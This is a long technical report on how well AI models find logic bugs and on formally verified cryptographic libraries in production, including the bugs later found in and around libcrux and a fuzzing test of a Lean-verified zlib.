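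*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test using 21 logic bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in two compression libraries. For each bug, the researchers gave the model the source code from before the fix. They counted the bug as found if the model submitted an input on which the old and fixed versions behaved differently. Each method had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run, and the researchers scored the inputs only after the run ended.

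They ran the test in two settings. In one, the model had only the code and had to infer the rule that the code was breaking. In the other, the researchers also told it the rule. The results for Claude Mythos 5 were:

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
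| Symbolic execution with a language model | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 confirmed (13 found by reading) |
| Fuzzing with a language model | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

In an informal correctness proof, the model writes an argument that the code is correct, but no proof checker verifies it. Symbolic execution comes closest to formal verification. An engine runs the program on unknowns instead of concrete values, and a solver looks for values that break a stated condition. As Pogorelec describes them, none of the four methods produces a machine-checked proof.

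The gap between reading the code and fuzzing it is too large to be chance, but with only 21 bugs, the gap between 11 and 8 could be. In the symbolic execution trial, the model found 13 bugs just by reading the source, and the engine confirmed only two of them. Adding a more rigorous tool to the model's reading helped very little on these bugs.

Telling the model the rule helped far more than the choice between the two best methods. It nearly doubled the score for code review and raised the number of bugs found by informal proofs from 8 to all 21. This suggests that the hard part of finding a logic bug is often knowing what the program is supposed to do, which a specification states. If so, writing a specification may be useful before anyone proves anything. Attempts at proof also expose bugs, as Anthropic found in its work on compiled libraries. The 95 to 100 percent scores are probably too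 optimistic for ordinary use, though, because the researchers knew which rule each bug broke, and supplying it also pointed the model toward the bug. A real specification may contain hundreds of rules, nearly all of which the code obeys.

Newer models found more bugs when given only the code to review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory could explain part of this rise, because the bugs and their fixes were public and newer models have usually trained on more recent text. The researchers tested for this by asking each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the code. Memory is a serious concern in this field. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites research in which models passed software engineering tests up to 4.9 times as often when the tests had leaked into their training data. It also cites a study of common vulnerability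 datasets that found 20 to 71 percent of the labels were wrong.

Korda and Evron conclude that real, previously unknown flaws make a better test. Anthropic's researchers also looked for such flaws and found them in macOS, the Rust compiler, the Linux component that checks small programs before the kernel runs them, and Caliptra, an open design for a chip component that checks firmware as a machine starts. Caliptra is the closest of these to authentication code. The Rust compiler is part of the trusted base of any proof about Rust source code. None of the 21 benchmark bugs is in authentication code, so the detection rates may not apply there.

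### The work of sorting reports

An OpenSSL advisory lists only the reports that the maintainers accepted, not the number they rejected. The benchmark scores also leave out false alarms, because a run could submit hundreds of useless inputs and still succeed with one good one. The researchers had the fixed version for comparison, but in practice no fixed version exists yet, and a person has to decide whether an odd result is a bug.

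Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* makes the same complaint about Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89 percent of the time, but not how often the model flagged sound code. The post adds that when independent researchers tested similar models, the ones that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible but nonexistent bugs in patched code.

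Even a low rate of false alarms adds up in a large library. Korda and Evron count 15,232 functions in OpenSSL. A reviewer that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would produce about 150 false reports, more than twice the 62 real flaws that OpenSSL fixed across five releases. For older tools that scan code for known patterns, Korda and Evron cite false-alarm rates from a few percent to over 40 percent, and a survey in which only about a fifth of developers used such tools.

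A bug-finding system can reduce false alarms by reporting only flaws it can demonstrate by running the code, but it then covers less. Korda and Evron's OpenAnt works this way. Before looking for flaws in OpenSSL, it narrows the 15,232 functions to 390 that outside input can reach, and then to 49 that seem exposed to attack, so it offers no evidence about the other 15,183. OpenAnt also excludes many logic errors and specification violations, because finding them requires reasoning about what a program should do. A missing tag check may well be among the excluded flaws.

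Accurate reports also take up maintainers' time. Six parties reported the same CMS crash before OpenSSL fixed it in April, and the maintainers had to read all six reports. They also wrote most of the repairs themselves. In January they adopted AISLE's fixes for five of the 12 flaws, and AISLE acknowledges that it needed the maintainers' knowledge to validate the findings. Larger organizations have struggled too. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met in mid-May about weaknesses that Mythos had found in the company's code and that Microsoft could not fix fast enough.

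Maintainers could use machine-checked proofs to do some of this sorting. If an AI-generated report claims that a repaired function still accepts an empty tag, but the maintainers have a proof that it doesn't, they can reject the report without studying it, unless it identifies a fault in the trusted base. Without a proof, someone has to check the report by hand.

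## Verified cryptographic libraries in production

Proofs that could settle such reports already exist for many cryptographic algorithms. Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel, Apple's devices and Amazon's cloud run verified cryptographic code, some of which has been in use for years.

Teams produce verified cryptographic code in two main ways. They can write the program in a language designed for verification, prove it correct there, and then generate C or assembly from it. Or they can build a proof about the C, assembly or Rust that engineers wrote. The choice has affected speed, upkeep and whether product teams would accept the code.

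### Writing code in order to prove it

The largest effort of the first kind was Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started in 2016 with the French institute Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. *Project Everest*, by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, reviews the project's successes and failures. The project's main library, HACL*, is written in Low*, a part of F* that resembles C. F* checks the proofs with the help of an SMT solver, and a tool called KaRaMeL then translates the programs into C. The team wrote the most speed-critical routines as assembly in a related language, Vale. HACL* has about 245,000 lines of F* and Vale source, which yield about 135,000 lines of verified C and assembly.

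A typical proof has two stages. The first shows that the C-like program computes a certain low-level function and touches only the memory it should. The second shows that this function agrees with a more abstract specification. Different people can work on the two stages at once. The team also avoided repeating proofs. For example, it wrote and proved HKDF, a key-derivation method built on HMAC, once for any hash function. This took about 100 lines, and a one-line definition then gives a C version for a particular hash.

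Fiat-Crypto, a framework for the Rocq proof assistant, covers arithmetic modulo large primes, which elliptic-curve signatures and key exchange depend on. Its developers proved general methods for this arithmetic correct, and the framework uses them to generate C for a particular prime and processor type. BoringSSL, Google's fork of OpenSSL, uses the generated code for the elliptic curves Curve25519 and P-256.

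The Formosa project uses a lower-level language, Jasmin, in which programmers choose individual registers and instructions but can still write loops and procedures. The Jasmin compiler has its own correctness proof in Rocq, which removes it from the trusted base. Researchers then use another proof assistant, EasyCrypt, to prove properties of the programs, which can include cryptographic security as well as functional correctness. The messaging service Signal and PQShield, a company that specializes in quantum-resistant cryptography, both use Formosa code.

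### Generated code in other people's products

Mozilla was the first major adopter of HACL*. About 17 algorithms in NSS, the cryptographic library in Firefox, now come from it. Mozilla could copy a few files for each algorithm into its own source tree, whereas most other libraries have to be built and shipped whole. Ahman and colleagues consider this a major reason for HACL*'s success.

WireGuard's developer, Jason Donenfeld, added Everest's Curve25519 code to the Linux kernel. Mozilla and WireGuard had been interested in an earlier, unverified version that used new Intel instructions, until testers found several bugs by comparing its output with that of other programs. The Everest team verified its own version of the design, which was also faster. Python adopted HACL*'s hash functions after a vulnerability, and later all of its HMAC variants.

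Many product engineers nevertheless disliked generated code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers who had to integrate the code worried that a product team could hardly own, extend or maintain it. The worry is reasonable because the proof no longer applies if a team edits the generated C by hand, and a team that wants to keep the proof needs somebody who knows F*.

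The Everest team tried to meet this objection by making the C look handwritten, with comments, ordinary formatting and extra parentheses to avoid compiler warnings. Customers could then review the code in the usual way, and maintain it if the researchers moved on. But Ahman and colleagues concede that verifying code in a mainstream language would in some cases have made customers easier to persuade.

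Customers also used the code in ways that its proofs had not allowed for. The libraries did not fully model running out of memory, so the team had to revise both code and proofs for Python. Callers written in C are not verified, so they may violate a function's API contract. The team therefore turned many of the conditions its proofs relied on into runtime checks. In the toy function `verify`, this would mean checking the tag's length inside the function instead of trusting the caller to do it.

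EverCrypt, the layer that Everest built on top of HACL* and its Vale assembly, can detect which instructions a processor supports and pick the fastest suitable implementation. Its proofs guarantee that the choice doesn't change the result. Adopters have left this part out. Most already had their own unverified code for the job, which covered more kinds of processor and did so more precisely, and none has yet asked for EverCrypt's version. Unverified code therefore decides which verified routine to call. If it chooses a routine that needs instructions the processor lacks, the routine's proof doesn't help, because the proof assumes that those instructions are available.

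Customers were more interested in another part of EverCrypt's design, its single interface to several algorithms. Python, for instance, needed one interface for all six members of the SHA-3 family.

### Proving the code that engineers wrote

Amazon Web Services (AWS) took the second route with much of AWS-LC, its fork of BoringSSL. The library performs trillions of cryptographic operations a day for Amazon's services. It is also the default cryptographic library for rustls, a widely used Rust implementation of TLS, according to Kostic's *AWS-LC Deploying Formally Verified PQ Crypto at Scale* (2026).

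Galois and AWS began with existing optimized routines. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* (2021) covers SHA-384 and AES-256-GCM, which encrypts a message and computes its authentication tag. The proofs use Galois's tool SAW, which compares a program with a specification written in the Cryptol language. They show that the program and specification give the same result and that the program has no memory errors, though SAW can handle a loop only within set limits on its length.

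By 2024 the verified algorithms included HMAC with SHA-384 and the signature scheme ECDSA on the curve P-384, as AWS (2024) reports. Each proof needed only 1,000 to 1,500 lines of SAW script, and the ECDSA proof ran in about 12 minutes. AWS runs its proofs on every proposed change to the library, so it can catch a change that breaks a verified algorithm before merging it.

In its ECDSA proof, AWS assumed that the "public" point multiplication is correct. This elliptic curve operation is used where no secrets are involved, such as in checking a signature, so the gap bears directly on authentication. For another signature scheme, Ed25519, AWS (2024) proved the machine code itself correct in the proof assistant HOL Light, with no assumptions about a compiler.

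Amazon's newer code implements ML-KEM and ML-DSA, US standards for key agreement and signatures that should resist quantum computers. Amazon Science's *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon* explains why ML-KEM is easy to get wrong. The algorithm works with remainders modulo 3,329, typically stored in 16-bit integers, which hold values up to 32,767. Fast code postpones taking the remainder as long as possible. Adding nine values of 3,328, the largest remainder, is safe, but adding a tenth causes an overflow. Tests rarely expose this mistake because typical values are much smaller than the worst case. Amazon's engineers therefore write the permitted range into each C function's contract, and a tool called CBMC checks that no permitted input can produce a value outside it.

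Kostic and Chapman (2026), in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, count 191 proofs for ML-KEM and 193 for ML-DSA that cover memory safety and overflow in the C code. Another 36 proofs for ML-KEM and 27 for ML-DSA, written in HOL Light, establish the functional correctness of the assembly routines. Engineers wrote the ML-KEM assembly proofs by hand. For two of the ML-DSA routines, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ML-KEM code, its proof and the ML-DSA code, and asked for the missing proof. Claude wrote a draft, which an engineer corrected with Claude's help.

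Most of the C code has no proof of functional correctness, although Kostic says that CBMC establishes it in some cases. This matters for signatures because a C function that accepted every signature, as Apple's faulty check did, could still be memory-safe and free of overflow. In a published document on the limits of its proofs, Amazon notes that people connected the CBMC and HOL Light results by hand.

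Apple verified its ML-KEM and ML-DSA code in corecrypto, the library behind encryption and signatures on more than 2.5 billion devices. Its engineers translated the C code into Cryptol by hand and used SAW to prove that the translation matched the C. A new tool from Galois then converted the Cryptol into the proof assistant Isabelle, where Apple had written out the official standards by hand. More than 50,000 proof steps connect the converted code to the standards. Apple also proved that each hand-optimized assembly routine is equivalent to the C routine it replaces, which is easier than comparing the assembly with the standard directly.

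Apple's proof covers each algorithm from the standard down to the C code, with two notable gaps. It assumes that the compiler is correct, and a limitation in SAW prevented it from covering every message length for ML-DSA, so Apple tested that part conventionally. Before release, the proof showed that an early version of Apple's ML-DSA code was missing a step, which caused wrong results in rare cases. Apple's existing tests had not caught the error.

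The security company Cryspen combines features of both routes in libcrux, a Rust library. Engineers write Rust with specifications and proof hints in the source files, and a tool called hax translates it into F*. The proofs cover SHA-3, ML-KEM and parts of ML-DSA. Firefox, Signal and the remote-login software OpenSSH use the library, although researchers have disputed how much its proofs guarantee. Microsoft is also verifying Rust code as engineers wrote it, in its SymCrypt library, which Windows uses.

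### Timing

Functionally correct code can still leak information through timing. If `verify` compared tags byte by byte and stopped at the first mismatch, an attacker could learn from the delay how many bytes of a guess were right.

Jasmin's compiler can use a type system to enforce that a program's timing doesn't depend on secrets. Kostic and Chapman list this property among those Amazon proves for its ML-KEM and ML-DSA assembly, though Kostic describes this as work in progress. Apple and Microsoft write their code in a style meant to avoid timing leaks but rely on testing and analysis to check it. This leaves more room for error, since a compiler can turn careful source code into machine code that leaks.

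Verification can still help find leaks. Cryspen and Google uncovered a timing attack while verifying ML-KEM, according to their *Using Formally Verified Post-Quantum Algorithms at Scale* (2025).

### Speed

Performance used to be a strong argument against verified code. HACL*'s first AES-GCM in plain C ran thousands of times slower than the Everest team's verified assembly, which was itself 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's. The team caught up only by porting OpenSSL's code to Vale and proving it correct as written. That code was so intricate that one researcher spent two days convinced it was wrong in a corner case before finding a proof that it was right.

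In September 2026 Ho and colleagues compared the main verified libraries with SymCrypt's existing C code and with OpenSSL, neither of which is verified. These are some of their results, with SymCrypt's C as the baseline:

| Operation | Verified code that was faster | Verified code that was level or slower |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 hashing | SymCrypt in Rust, by 8%; AWS-LC, by about the same | HACL*, by over 40% |
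| AES-GCM | HACL*, by 20–40% | SymCrypt in Rust, by about 11%; libcrux, 6–12 times slower |
| ML-KEM, sending or receiving a key | SymCrypt in Rust, 1.3–1.4 times as fast; Formosa, 2–3 times | |
| ML-DSA, signing | Formosa, 4–5 times as fast | SymCrypt in Rust, level |
| ML-DSA, checking a signature | SymCrypt in Rust, 2.3–2.5 times as fast; Formosa, about 3 times | |

On AES-GCM, OpenSSL was 20–40% faster than SymCrypt and about as fast as HACL*. On SHA-256, SymCrypt's Rust code was about 40% slower than its C code, and HACL* and libcrux were no faster than the Rust code.

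HACL* is among the fastest on AES-GCM and among the slowest on SHA-3, largely because of how much effort people put into optimizing each routine, so these figures don't show a fixed slowdown from verification. Formosa's lead similarly reflects careful assembly. Ho and colleagues work on SymCrypt's Rust code themselves. They ran everything on one Intel processor, so rankings may differ on other machines. Their ML-DSA and SHA-2 code is experimental and not yet part of the SymCrypt that Microsoft ships.

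Proofs can make optimization easier. Amazon uses an automatic tool to reorder assembly instructions for particular processors. Its engineers wrote their proofs so that they don't depend on the order, so they can rerun the tool without redoing the proof. Replacing the standard ML-KEM reference code with code optimized and verified this way made AWS-LC's ML-KEM operations 2.0 to 2.4 times as fast.

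### Go's extended GCD

The programming language Go uses a small function to make RSA keys, which many systems use for signatures. The function is an example of how a proof can fail to carry over to the code that cites it, and of how people can repair this. Arquint (2026), in *GCD*, set out to prove the function correct.

The function takes two positive integers a and n and computes their greatest common divisor. If the divisor is 1, it also finds the inverse of a modulo n, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by a modulo n. An RSA private key contains such an inverse. The algorithm starts with u = a and v = n and repeatedly makes them smaller. Alongside, it updates four coefficients so that two equations always hold:

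u = A·a − B·n
v = D·n − C·a

When u and v are both odd and v is at least as large as u, the algorithm replaces v by v − u. Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that the new C should be A + C and the new D should be B + D. To keep these numbers small, the algorithm may subtract n from the first sum and a from the second. This is safe only if it does both, because the two changes then cancel:

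(B + D − a)·n − (A + C − n)·a = (B + D)·n − (A + C)·a

BoringSSL's version uses one test to decide whether to subtract from both sums, A + C and B + D, or from neither. Go's version, supposedly a direct port, tested each sum separately. With a = 1 and n = 3, the algorithm starts with A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 and D = 1. In the first step, v becomes 2. The sum A + C is 1, which is less than n, so C becomes 1. But B + D is also 1, which is not less than a, so Go subtracted a and set D to 0. This breaks the second equation, D·n − C·a = v, because the left side is 0·3 − 1·1 = −1 and v is 2.

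Go's comments justified the function by citing a proof in Fiat-Crypto, but that proof did not cover Go's code. Strictly, it did not cover BoringSSL's either, because engineers had written BoringSSL's C by hand and researchers had proved a separate version of the algorithm, with no formal link between the two. The programmer who wrote Go's code and three reviewers all missed the difference.

Arquint found the mismatch when a proof in Gobra, a verifier for Go programs, failed. Claude Code, an AI agent helping with the proof, suggested that the separate tests might be the cause. But it kept treating the code as correct, and Arquint had to prompt it several times before it compared Go's version with the proven algorithm. Go's version also allowed a to be larger than n, while the older proof required a to be smaller.

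Neither mismatch turned out to produce wrong keys. Arquint proved that the two tests can disagree only after u has reached its final value, and the algorithm never uses the faulty coefficients after that. When Arquint reported the problem in March 2026, before this proof existed, the worst consequence that Arquint and a Go maintainer could identify was that key generation might fail. Claude could not prove the old code correct in April, but a newer version of Claude did in August.

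The repair uses one test for both subtractions and avoids copying numbers, which makes the function about 24% faster on average. Go's developers have merged it for version 1.28. Gobra checks the old and new versions of the function in 34 seconds, so a project can rerun the proof after every change. The proof assumes that 14 small helper functions, 117 lines in all, are correct, and it doesn't check for integer overflow.

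### Tags and signatures, but rarely logins

For authentication, the striking thing is how far up the software these proofs reach. HMAC has verified implementations in Python and AWS-LC, and Ed25519 and ECDSA have proofs in AWS-LC, with the gap described above. Above the algorithms, coverage thins out quickly. Project Everest is a good guide to this because its original plan covered every layer of a secure web connection:

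| Layer in the 2016 plan | What the project achieved |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic algorithms | Verified code in Firefox, Linux, Python and other products |
| Certificates | A verified parser for their encoding, but only in OCaml, not in the efficient C that the team wanted |
| TLS | Verified encryption of the traffic; a working handshake without a finished proof |
| HTTPS, including cookies | Not attempted |

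The first row is mostly arithmetic. The later rows contain much of the logic for authenticating servers and users, including the handshake, where the server proves its identity, and cookies, which are a common way to keep users logged in.

Certificates are hard to process correctly partly because their format is complicated. The Everest researchers had to distill four standards documents, several hundred pages long, into about 6,700 lines of F*. They proved that the format has only one valid encoding for each piece of data, so an attacker cannot change the bytes of a signed certificate without changing what it says. They also tested their formalization on nearly 20,000 real certificates and revocation lists. After reading a certificate, a validator must still check every signature in the chain, the dates, what each certificate may be used for, and whether the name matches the server.

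Two academic projects, ARMOR and Verdict, are the main exceptions. Each produced a certificate validator with machine-checked proofs, ARMOR in the proof assistant Agda and Verdict in Rust with the verifier Verus. For the TLS handshake, a newer implementation called Bert13 has largely completed what Everest left unfinished. Its developers combined several tools to prove security properties of an executable Rust program, but no single theorem yet covers the whole protocol.

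Parsers can also be verified. Everest's parser generator, EverParse, turns a description of a message format into verified C. Since 2021, Microsoft's cloud has used this code to check the outer headers of every message that passes through its network virtualization software. Product engineers accepted generated code more readily for parsing than for cryptography, perhaps because they had used unverified parser generators for decades. But these headers are used to route the message, and parsing them correctly doesn't establish who sent it.

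Login logic is further from this kind of proof. Amazon has studied Signature Version 4, the protocol that signs requests to its services, and *Cryptographic Protocol Verification in AWS* (Petcher, 2020) gives it as an example of protocol verification. Such verification proves a theorem about messages, so each service still needs code that applies the protocol correctly.

Nearly all the flaws that OpenSSL fixed in 2026 through August lay outside the approved algorithms, which are the kind of code that verified libraries cover best. This suggests that verifying only the algorithms would miss many flaws. Verifying them is still worthwhile, since an error in a signature routine can affect every program that uses it.

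Login code lacks the clear standards that made cryptographic algorithms attractive to verify. The Everest team faced this problem with Windows network software, where the only specification for some message formats was the behavior of the existing code. The engineers had to work out what that code accepted, decide which behavior was intended, and compare old and new versions on many inputs before they could replace it. A company verifying its login system would probably have to start the same way.

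## Bugs found in and around verified code

Verified libraries have bugs too, and some public records are detailed enough to show where each bug was in relation to the proof. The fullest record is for libcrux, Cryspen's partly verified Rust library.

### Wrong digests on some Arm machines

In November 2025 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux generated different ML-DSA public keys and signatures from the same seed on an Apple machine and on an Arm server running Alpine Linux.

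Some Arm processors have an instruction that performs one step of SHA-3. Where the compiler could not use it, libcrux ran a software substitute that no proof covered. The substitute passed on the wrong arguments, which corrupted the digests. According to GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), this led to invalid signatures and wrong shared secrets. Even processors with the instruction could be affected, because some compilers don't use it unless the developer enables it.

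Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen, who introduced the bug, later explained that the Arm machines used for testing never ran the faulty path. Running NIST's test vectors for SHA-3 on one affected machine would have exposed the bug.

### Sixteen reports in a month

In February and March 2026, Symbolic Software, a firm that sells cryptographic audits, published four posts reporting 16 more bugs in Cryspen's code. Some copies of the posts now name CE Labs instead of Cryspen, but CE Labs is a spin-off that Cryspen introduced only on June 25, in *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).

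The 16 bugs fall into four groups according to where they lay:

| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Examples | Did the running code misbehave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code or behavior that no proof covered | 12 | Signature checks, wrappers, a message counter, missing certificate validation | Yes |
| Model of a processor instruction | 1 | A multiplication defined as squaring | No |
| Specification of the algorithm | 2 | Two errors in the formal definition of ML-KEM | No |
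| Proof | 1 | A false lemma about decoding | No |

The tally shows that users of these libraries were exposed mainly to mistakes in the unproved parts. It does not give a bug rate for verified code, because Symbolic Software chose where to look and nobody has searched the proved and unproved parts with equal effort.

Several of the 12 were in authentication code. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) describes a component that lets the TLS library rustls use libcrux. The component's check for ECDSA signatures on the curve P-256 rejected about three quarters of valid signatures. Such a signature contains two 32-byte numbers, and the usual encoding adds a zero byte in front of any number whose highest bit is 1. The code accepted only numbers of exactly 32 bytes. Each number has a highest bit of 0 half the time, so a valid signature passed only a quarter of the time. The toy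 function `verify` must accept every correct tag and nothing else. This code broke the first half of that rule, which made the component nearly useless but let no forgeries through. Ordinary testing should have caught the bug, since the chance of ten random valid signatures all passing was about one in a million.

The client in Bertie, Cryspen's implementation of TLS 1.3, checked that the server could sign with the key in its certificate, but did not check the certificate's name, dates or issuer. Apple's code in 2014 checked the certificate but not the server's signature. Either omission lets an impostor pose as another website. Researchers had verified cryptographic properties of Bertie's handshake, but such properties can hold even when the client is talking to the wrong party. Cryspen describes Bertie as minimal and low-level, but Symbolic Software doesn't accept that a TLS client can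 omit these checks.

Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) describes two other faults in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures. The standard requires the verifier to reject a signature if certain numbers in it are too large. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit should have been 130,994, but the code used 262,066. The signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject a signature. The second fault was a missing limit on the last row of another part of the signature.

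An honest signer never exceeds either limit, so tests that sign a message and then verify it would pass. But the holder of a private key could produce a signature that libcrux accepted and other programs rejected. The missing limit also allowed more than one encoding of the same signature. This breaks strong unforgeability, the requirement that nobody without the key can make a new valid signature, even for a message the key holder has already signed. Symbolic Software suggests that the same gap could help a forger, but does not demonstrate a forgery.

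Libcrux's build system checked the proofs of 27 ML-DSA modules, mostly arithmetic and encoding. It "admitted" the rest, including the top-level signing and verifying code, so F* accepted them without checking. Cryspen fixed both faults on March 4 and credited the discoverer. In May, RustSec (2026), which publishes security advisories for Rust, described another fault in libcrux's ML-DSA verification. The version for Intel's AVX2 instructions could accept an invalid signature if the attacker had generated the public key maliciously.

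Two faults from the February reports show how mistakes arise in the code around verified routines. The verified AES-GCM routine in libcrux correctly reported an error when a message failed authentication, but a wrapper around it crashed the program instead of passing on the error. The correct line was in the file, commented out. In hpke-rs, a Cryspen library for public-key encryption, a 32-bit message counter could wrap around to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and repeat nonces, the same problem that had undermined WPA2. The code's overflow check compared the counter against a limit that a 32-bit number cannot reach. Rust's debug builds would have stopped the program when the counter wrapped, but the release builds that users run would not.

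### Cryspen's reply

Cryspen replied on February 12, before the ML-DSA and TLS reports appeared. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) argues that proofs remove whole classes of error from large parts of the code, so testers and reviewers can concentrate on the rest, but does not claim that a library with proofs has no bugs. In Bhargavan's experience over a decade, bugs had repeatedly appeared in platform-specific code, wrappers and interfaces, while large verified components stayed free of them.

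The best long-term evidence for this comes from HACL*, which has been in use since 2017 and has been through years of review and testing in Firefox and Linux. It has 135,000 lines of verified C and assembly and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting C. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the supporting code, for example when they ran it on platforms that the project did not test. If "more often" means at least three bugs, the supporting code had over 100 times as many known bugs per line as the verified code. This is a crude figure based on one developer's account, and it doesn't count bugs that nobody has found.

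Bhargavan makes a more modest case for libcrux, describing it as a young, pre-release library with only some modules verified. The compiler, the system libraries, hax and F* itself all have to be trusted or tested. Cryspen says its repository documents what it has proved, that every change must pass verification again, and that people should talk to the developers before relying on the library. On this account, the reported bugs were where an informed user would expect them. After describing the known bugs, the reply claims that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

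Symbolic Software complained that the reply mentioned only two of the six bugs known by then and left out the repeated nonces in hpke-rs. It also directly tested the claim about verified code.

### Errors in the specification and the proof

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) presents three faults in the ML-KEM proofs. One is in the formal definition of decompression, which turns a small stored number x back into a larger one. The standard multiplies x by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ, where d is the number of bits stored, and rounds to the nearest whole number. In whole-number arithmetic, this means adding half the divisor before dividing:

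⌊(3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2ᵈ⌋

The specification's decompression formula added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). The constant 1,664 is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software says that the specification's formula and the correct one disagree on every input, which is slightly too strong. At d = 11, one of the values ML-KEM uses, both formulas give 0 for x = 0, and they disagree on roughly a third of inputs.

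The specification of encryption also left out a step that converts a polynomial from one representation back to another before it is added to others. Both errors had been in the specification since its first version in August 2024. The Rust code was right in both places.

The third fault was in a lemma, a smaller statement used in a larger proof. The lemma was that a function for reading 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, returns only 0 or 1. Someone had apparently copied the bound from the version for 1-bit numbers. The lemma is false, so no correct check could have passed it. But the build system skipped modules classed as slow unless someone changed a setting, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that changed it. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module as verified for correctness.

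Whether there was a bug "in the verified code" depends on what that phrase means. If it means the Rust code that users run, these examples don't contradict Bhargavan's claim, because that code gave the right answers. But Cryspen stated in its documentation that the correctness of particular modules had been established, when it had not. The statement that every change must pass verification again is also hard to reconcile with a default that skips some verification.

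These specification errors remained because nobody completed the proofs that would have exposed them. If the Rust code is right and the specification is wrong, a proof that the code meets the specification must fail. The two errors in HACL* were more dangerous because the code had met the specification, and the team had to change both the code and the proofs.

The proofs for the AVX2 version of ML-DSA rely on a model of a processor's multiplication instruction. Because of a copying mistake, the model's definition multiplies x by itself instead of by y. F* did not detect the mistake because the developers had hidden the definition from the solver. F* relied instead on axioms that describe ordinary multiplication, which contradict the definition. The processor still multiplies correctly, and Symbolic Software does not identify any faulty routine that passed verification because of the contradiction.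 But a completed proof for this version of the code would have been weaker evidence of correctness than it seemed.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) analyzes 13 faults in libcrux and hpke-rs, nine of them in unverified code. One of the faults, a byte-order mistake, caused real decryption failures in Signal's quantum-resistant encryption. Kobeissi finds the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library. According to the paper, the projects differ in how well they document the limits of their proofs and whether they run the proofs on every change.

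The two companies also argued about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account and then used the fixes without credit. Bhargavan asked reviewers to report privately and allow time for investigation. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) also says that Cryspen asked for the 2025 advisory to name an internal package that few users would recognize. But in the public discussion that Joe Birr-Pixton (ctz, 2025) opened to propose the advisory, a RustSec maintainer first suggested naming that package, and Cryspen agreed.

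### The translation from Rust

Even a completed proof about libcrux covers only the F* code that hax generates from the Rust. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) examines that translation and finds that hax provides genuine verification for simple arithmetic and loops over a fixed range. F* rejected a false claim that the researchers attached to such code.

The researchers wrote five small programs that compiled, passed their tests and went through hax without a warning, although the F* version of each missed something important for security. F* fully accepted three of them. In one, the F* library declares a bit-rotation function without defining what it computes, so F* cannot distinguish a rotation by 16 places from one by 15. In another, a developer's unproved assumption contradicts the code, and F* can prove anything from a contradiction. The third depends on arithmetic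 overflow, which the F* model treats as a crash but release builds of Rust allow.

These programs are demonstrations, not bugs found in libcrux. Bhargavan had already named hax among the things that need testing, and the five programs show which parts of it to test. One gap, in the handling of certain loops, needed only a one-line fix, and Symbolic Software told hax's maintainers about it before publishing.

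### Fuzzing a verified zlib

The libcrux reports came from people reading code and comparing it with a standard. The test of a verified zlib in April 2026, by contrast, used an AI agent and ran the same kind of search over proved and unproved code. Ten AI agents had written the program, lean-zip, together with its proofs in Lean. Its main theorem covers any input smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

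kirancodes.me describes how the author removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, because an agent that knew the code was verified might give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 files by hand modeled on known zlib vulnerabilities. It found four inputs that caused crashes.

These crashes revealed two bugs. The Lean runtime added the size of a header to a requested buffer size without checking whether the sum was too large for the processor to represent. An extremely large request therefore produced a tiny buffer, which the program then overran. Every version of Lean up to that time had this bug, so it could affect programs unrelated to compression. The other bug was in lean-zip's code for reading archives, which no theorem covered. That code read a size from the file and tried to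 reserve that much memory without checking whether the size was valid.

The search found no memory errors in the Lean code itself. The author calls this the remarkable result and compares it with tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which researchers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization passes. The author concludes that verification is only as strong as the properties people choose to prove and the foundations the proofs rely on.

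The result is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs with no proofs, and Claude's assessment credited Lean's type system. The tools also reported only crashes and memory errors, so they would have missed a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes. The main theorem would hold even for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, though lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the safety of the language and the weakness of the runtime than about whether the proved functions are correct.

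### Bugs in the verification tools

A proof tool can reject something true or accept something false. Users notice wrong rejections because they get in the way of their work, but wrong acceptances are harder to notice because they look the same as successful proofs.

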